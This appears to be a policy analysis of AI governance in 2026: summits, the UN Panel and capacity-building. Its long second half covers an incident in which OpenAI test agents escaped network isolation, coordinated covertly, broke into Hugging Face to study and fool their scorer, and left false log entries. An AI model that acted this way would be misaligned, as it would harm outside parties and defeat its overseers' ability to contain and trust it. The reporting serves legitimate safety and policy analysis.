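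Fear of catastrophe and demand for access to AI don't divide neatly between rich and poor governments. On 23 November 2026, Barbados and the United Nations held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also asked for more investment in the Global South's ability to use and manage AI. The control initiative may have come from richer countries, since Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* quotes a Finnish minister saying the summit responded to a call by the leaders of Finland and Norway.

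Xinhua's Chinese-language report of the summit omits the control initiative. It instead reports Mottley as saying that safety and inclusion are inseparable, and that a country that can't understand and regulate AI systems can't protect its people. Both reports are short and had to leave something out, but a Chinese reader would think the summit was mostly about capacity.

### Sharing chips and testers

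A country that can't afford its own safety institute could share one with its neighbours. The UN Panel suggests regional institutes, as well as secondments to give regulators some technical experience. The European Union's AI Office already tests models for many countries, but no regional body elsewhere is known to have tested a frontier model.

At Bridgetown, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, funded jointly by governments, businesses and philanthropies. Saudi Arabia and Kenya have also promoted an international network for building AI capacity, for which 14 countries had nominated institutions, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. The 14 countries include Brazil, China, Ethiopia, India, Senegal, and Trinidad and Tobago. It isn't clear who will pay for the network or whether its members will test models.

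A region could use shared chips to run open-weight models, which anyone can download, and test them without asking the developer. But the chips would not give it access to an unreleased closed model, which the developer can refuse to share even with Britain. The businesses that contribute would also have their own interests, since a company that supplies chips to a new region is building a market there.

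In its November brief, the Panel encourages countries to adapt open models or build narrow systems for particular tasks, and says they can "sidestep many AI risks" this way, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). This is reasonable advice about the risks of using a frontier model, but it doesn't protect a country from an attack by someone abroad who uses one. Open models also carry a risk because anyone who retrains them can weaken or remove their safeguards, as the Panel said in July.

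Poorer countries have some power as customers. The Panel advises them to test models in local languages and dialects before using them in public services (Boechat, 2026, *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*). A health ministry could make such a test a condition of purchase. Many richer governments require less, and only 39% of OECD members require a risk assessment before a public body starts using AI.

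Experts at a Geneva side event described by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, a German political foundation, pointed to the same kind of leverage over markets, energy and public purchasing. They were encouraged by the campaign against landmines, in which small and medium-sized states worked with civil society to win a ban. But the United States and China never joined the landmine treaty, which weakens the comparison. A developer can also easily ignore a single small country, though it would find it harder to turn away ten health ministries buying together.

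### A wider audience, or different evidence?

The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies, and a law centre in Delhi gathered participants at the same Geneva site straight after the Global Dialogue to discuss how it had gone. The Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that participants wanted more openness about who shapes the Dialogue's agenda and what material goes into it, and asked what inclusion would require "beyond symbolic participation". They also raised language equity, the lack of money in the Global South, red lines, and a principle that AI must remain controllable.

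These participants came from civil society, universities, companies and international bodies, so they can't speak for a one-person delegation. But their complaint about the agenda is serious, because someone who doesn't know how the organisers chose a meeting's evidence attends as an observer rather than a participant.

The UN Panel is a better test of whether participation changes the evidence itself. Eight of its 40 members are from African countries, whereas nearly all the writers of the 2026 Safety Report work in Europe or North America. The Panel's July report gives far more space to languages and unequal access than the Safety Report does. Some of the research it cites on these subjects is by its own members, including Tuka Alhanai's work on African languages and an estimate by Anna Korhonen and others that more than 1,000 languages already have the foundations AI developers would need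 to include them. The choice of members therefore probably affected the choice of evidence. But Alhanai is from the United Arab Emirates and Korhonen is from Finland, so what they study seems to have mattered more than where they come from.

Governments may also have influenced the Panel's questions. In July its members listed possible subjects for future briefs, including the environment, child safety and financial markets, but not capacity-building. The Panel chose capacity-building for its second brief after a Dialogue where gaps in computing power, data and skills were a main theme. It had promised to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes, but the approaching summit in Bridgetown was also a good reason to choose that subject.

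Someone still has to run a test to produce new evidence. The Tigrinya study needed a free translation tool, 1,000 sentences, a few native speakers and a doctor, but no data centre or developer's permission. Most of the researchers worked at universities abroad, but a teaching hospital in Ethiopia could run the same test on the next model its government planned to buy. The UN Panel could use the results only if the hospital published them before the Panel finished writing its next report.

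## How did the 2026 AI break-ins reach diplomats?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. By the end of September, the UN Panel had published a brief on the break-in, the heads of both companies had spoken to the UN Security Council, and the United States and China had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Most of the dates are public, so readers can trace how evidence of the break-in got from a company's computers to the texts that governments adopted.

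### The break-ins

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a test of how well several models could exploit software flaws, for which the company had reduced the models' safeguards. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble. The company meant its agents to work separately and without internet access, but they got around both restrictions, left messages for one another, and began looking for ways to cheat. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents joined in and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

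Other companies then reported their own cases. Anthropic disclosed four between 30 July and 9 September. It had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Britain's AI Security Institute had a similar problem in one of its tests and paused its riskiest work.

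The table counts days from 11 July, when the agents began their attack on Hugging Face by METR's account.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days from the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents first reach the internet without permission | 46 before |
| 1 July | The UN Panel publishes its first report | 10 before |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses a break-in | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | 10 |
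| 30 July | Anthropic makes the first of its disclosures | 19 |
| 26 August | METR and OpenAI publish their investigations | 46 |
| 21 September | The UN Panel publishes its brief | 72 |
| 23 September | The Security Council meets on frontier AI | 74 |
| 25 September | The US and China announce an incident channel | 76 |
| 20 October | G7 digital ministers meet, and the chair issues a statement | 101 |
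| 9 November | Governments and companies sign the Paris declaration | 121 |
| November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen | About four months |

Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and its staff connected the alarm to the attack the next day. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) correctly said that its security team had discovered the activity "internally", but the discovery came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

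Counting the delay from 11 July also makes OpenAI look faster than it was. In late May, one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' messages and internet use. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not recognise the significance of this. Sam Altman had lunch with the G7 leaders on 17 June, though there is no sign that he knew about the finding. Governments opened the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 July. The first delay was therefore inside the company, where a finding that would have interested the governments in Geneva had not reached the people who could have passed it on.

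### Six days at OpenAI

METR sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for a planned two-day visit starting on 29 July. After they raised questions about the data and pointed out gaps in it, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. They had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the agents' work and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

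OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine. The earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's response were out of scope. A minister who reads METR's report will learn a lot about how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them in May.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though METR again said that the report notes any redaction important to its conclusions. METR also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, the investigators admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions. Governments should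 read this unusually frank footnote alongside the findings.

Those limits matter because much else relies on the same evidence, and most of what any diplomat has read about the case passed through OpenAI at some point. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI relied on disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human* page. Hugging Face had its own records and published a 23-page report in late July, but OpenAI contributed to that report too (Fortune, 2026).

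### Why did the agents do it?

On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, METR concluded instead that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that the models could fool it. The models had quickly found a way to produce the correct answers, but they believed the scorer would reject any answer they had obtained by cheating.

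OpenAI's August account partly agrees. It still calls looking for solutions online a "primary driver", but adds that many agents kept attacking days after they had the right answer. The scorer never ran the check the agents expected, so these attacks did not raise their scores.

The difference would matter to anyone negotiating about tests. Testers can hide answers better from models that steal them, but they can't fully trust the record if models study how they are being judged and tamper with it. METR found false entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small in scale. A day after METR published, Jackson and Ford (2026) still gave the simpler motive in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, writing that the agents had attacked Hugging Face "to obtain the answers".

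There is also a dispute about how unusual the case was. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", as quoted in Ammon News' *OpenAI releases its official report on the Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's explanation is that the test included impossible tasks, the model kept trying for a very long time, and agents drew one another away from their assigned goals. Its figures support the point about impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

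Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, had a different emphasis, saying in the United Nations press release about the brief that this was "not an isolated observation of misaligned goals" and that it raised serious questions about how developers train agents. Both statements can be true. This exact combination may well be rare, but OpenAI also found that complex cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model. The other companies' cases show that the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, but they are weaker evidence for the Panel's further worry that agents will hide what they are doing, because Anthropic found no concealment in its four cases.

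The Panel's members also gave a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. They called this the "immediate lesson" but described the risk from training as more serious. They defined loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, but did not estimate how likely a severe case was.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the Panel was wrong to explain the break-ins mainly as misalignment. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do". OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it, and left the rules weak. They argue that calling the result misalignment presents a company's failure as a technical mystery and leads governments towards technical fixes instead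 of legal liability. They also object to passages in the brief that treat the agents' written reasoning as if it revealed humanlike motives.

They have a point about liability, which the brief discusses mostly as a source of difficult questions, such as how to prove causation and what counts as reasonable care. Their contrast between misalignment and misconduct is less convincing. OpenAI did not want its agents to attack another company, and METR found agents that joined the attack after recognising that it was outside their task. A system that pursues something its developer didn't intend is misaligned, and the developer can still be at fault for building it and monitoring it poorly. The brief says that the agents' behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices". A delegation could accept the Panel's account of the cause and still ask for stricter liability.

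### What the news stories changed

The Panel published its brief as an "advance unedited version" so that leaders would have it in time for the General Assembly's main week of speeches. Few of them are likely to have read all of it, and the short versions contained mistakes.

One mistake was in the dates of the attack on Hugging Face. According to the Panel's web page, the agents' whole series of actions, from evading network restrictions to entering Hugging Face's systems, took place between May and July. The UN's news service shortened this to a hack of Hugging Face "between May and July", in a story that Global Issues reprinted as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). The attack lasted only a few days in July, but a reader of the UN story would think the company had been under attack for weeks without noticing. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents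 are unraveling* (2026), published the same day, correctly calls the attack "July's breach".

Even the investigators gave inconsistent dates for the period that OpenAI allowed them to study. METR's report gives 26 June to 13 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the three investigators, gives 7 to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts came from the shorter period, so the findings don't change, but the summary's dates leave out the weeks in which OpenAI had its best chance to act.

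The UN story also says that some agents chose to "sacrifice" themselves for the group. The agents did use that word, but METR reports only that they took part in experiments that might make them fail their own test. The story explains misalignment as AI agents acting "in a similar way to a threat", which may be a garbled reference to insider threats. A diplomat relying on that explanation would not learn that misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what people intended.

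According to the headline, the Panel "calls for" stronger safeguards, but the Panel says it made no recommendations. The reporter's wording is partly understandable, because Panel member Qinghua Lu said in the press release that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones", which most people would take as a recommendation.

### Before the Security Council

France, which held the Security Council presidency in September, called a ministerial briefing on frontier AI. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes it as the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. On the day of the briefing, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics, so at least one government had experienced a break-in as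 well as read reports about them.

The speakers included Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face (Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). Altman asked for rapid and accurate systems for reporting and classifying AI incidents, and for secure channels for governments and technical experts to share information about emerging threats (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). Two months earlier, his own company had learned of an attack only after the victim did, so he has both an interest in how reporting rules are designed and some relevant experience.

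*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* shows how a finding changes when a scientist uses it to argue for a policy. Bengio told ministers that agents from leading companies had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating, which is broadly what the investigations found. He did not mention that OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards for the test, which ministers would need to know to judge how likely the same thing is in ordinary use. He also said that "many independent experts" had validated such behaviour. That may be fair for AI agents in general, but only three people carried out the published independent investigation of the Hugging Face case.

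Bengio then called for licences for frontier AI, compulsory liability insurance, and proof of safety before a developer trains or releases a system. The Panel's brief had presented practices from other industries only as options. He was entitled to give his own views, but Reuters introduced him as the Panel's co-chair, so ministers may have assumed that the Panel agreed with all his proposals.

The United States replied with an objection about who should govern AI, which did not depend on how strong the evidence was. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

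### From Washington to Shenzhen

Two days later, Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington with the agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel. The Associated Press report *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) says that the summit produced no major breakthroughs and that China's one-page statement was "light on details". Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) says the dialogue is for exchanging views on the risks and benefits of AI. Neither report mentions Hugging Face or a definition of an "AI incident".

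Without a common definition of an AI incident, the two governments could easily disagree about when to use the channel. If the July attack happened again, American AI agents would have broken into an American company, and officials in Washington might see no reason to tell Beijing. If the agents had also opened a database in Shanghai, Chinese officials would expect a call, perhaps before the developer knew its agents were involved. Bengio had asked the Security Council for such a definition earlier that week.

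Less is on record about the talks in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Bessent made the most specific claim, that the two countries had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

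Bessent may have described the conversation accurately. Leaders often agree on things their officials don't write down, and the Chinese phrase about human control is consistent with his account. But another government can't hold either side to an unwritten agreement, and the two sides may remember it differently.

The summer's evidence also seems to have had little influence on the claim. The break-ins were not military, and people were formally in charge of every test, but none of them understood what the agents were doing until 19 July. A rule requiring a human to be involved would help only if that person could see what the system was doing and had time to stop it.

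### Would the talks have happened anyway?

The US and China would very probably have started official talks on AI without the break-ins. Their presidents had agreed to the talks in May, before anyone outside OpenAI could have known about its agents. A scholar at Tsinghua University proposed an incident channel the same month. Xinhua called the November meeting the "next round", and the White House called it the "next" high-level exchange, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel amid push for 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Both phrases suggest that some exchange had already taken place. The leaders met in Washington for a state visit and in Shenzhen for a regional economic summit, so neither meeting depended on AI.

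The incident channel also resembles another plan from the September summit, where the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Officials already designing one emergency line could have added another without reading METR's report.

The break-ins may still have affected the details. Before July, a channel for AI incidents would have been a precaution against hypothetical events. By September, several companies had reported real cases, and it would have been awkward to announce a dialogue on AI risks that ignored them. A draft dated before 21 July would help settle this by showing whether the channel was already on the list, but neither government has released one.

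The evidence for an effect is stronger in the G7. The chair's statement in October added loss of control to the risks that the G7's digital ministers had listed in May, and the Paris declaration named misalignment three weeks later. Governments had used similar language in Seoul in 2024, so the wording didn't have to come from the break-ins. But the main summit declarations had omitted the subject since then, and it returned within four months of the attack.

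Much less attention has gone to a gap that the case revealed in most proposals for testing AI. These proposals, including the American order of June 2026, concern models that a company is about to release, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was for internal use only. Even a rule that every frontier model must pass an outside test before release would not have applied to it. OpenAI first described it as a "pre-release model" and corrected this a week later, saying that it had never intended to release it. The European Union's rules may not cover such a model either, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).
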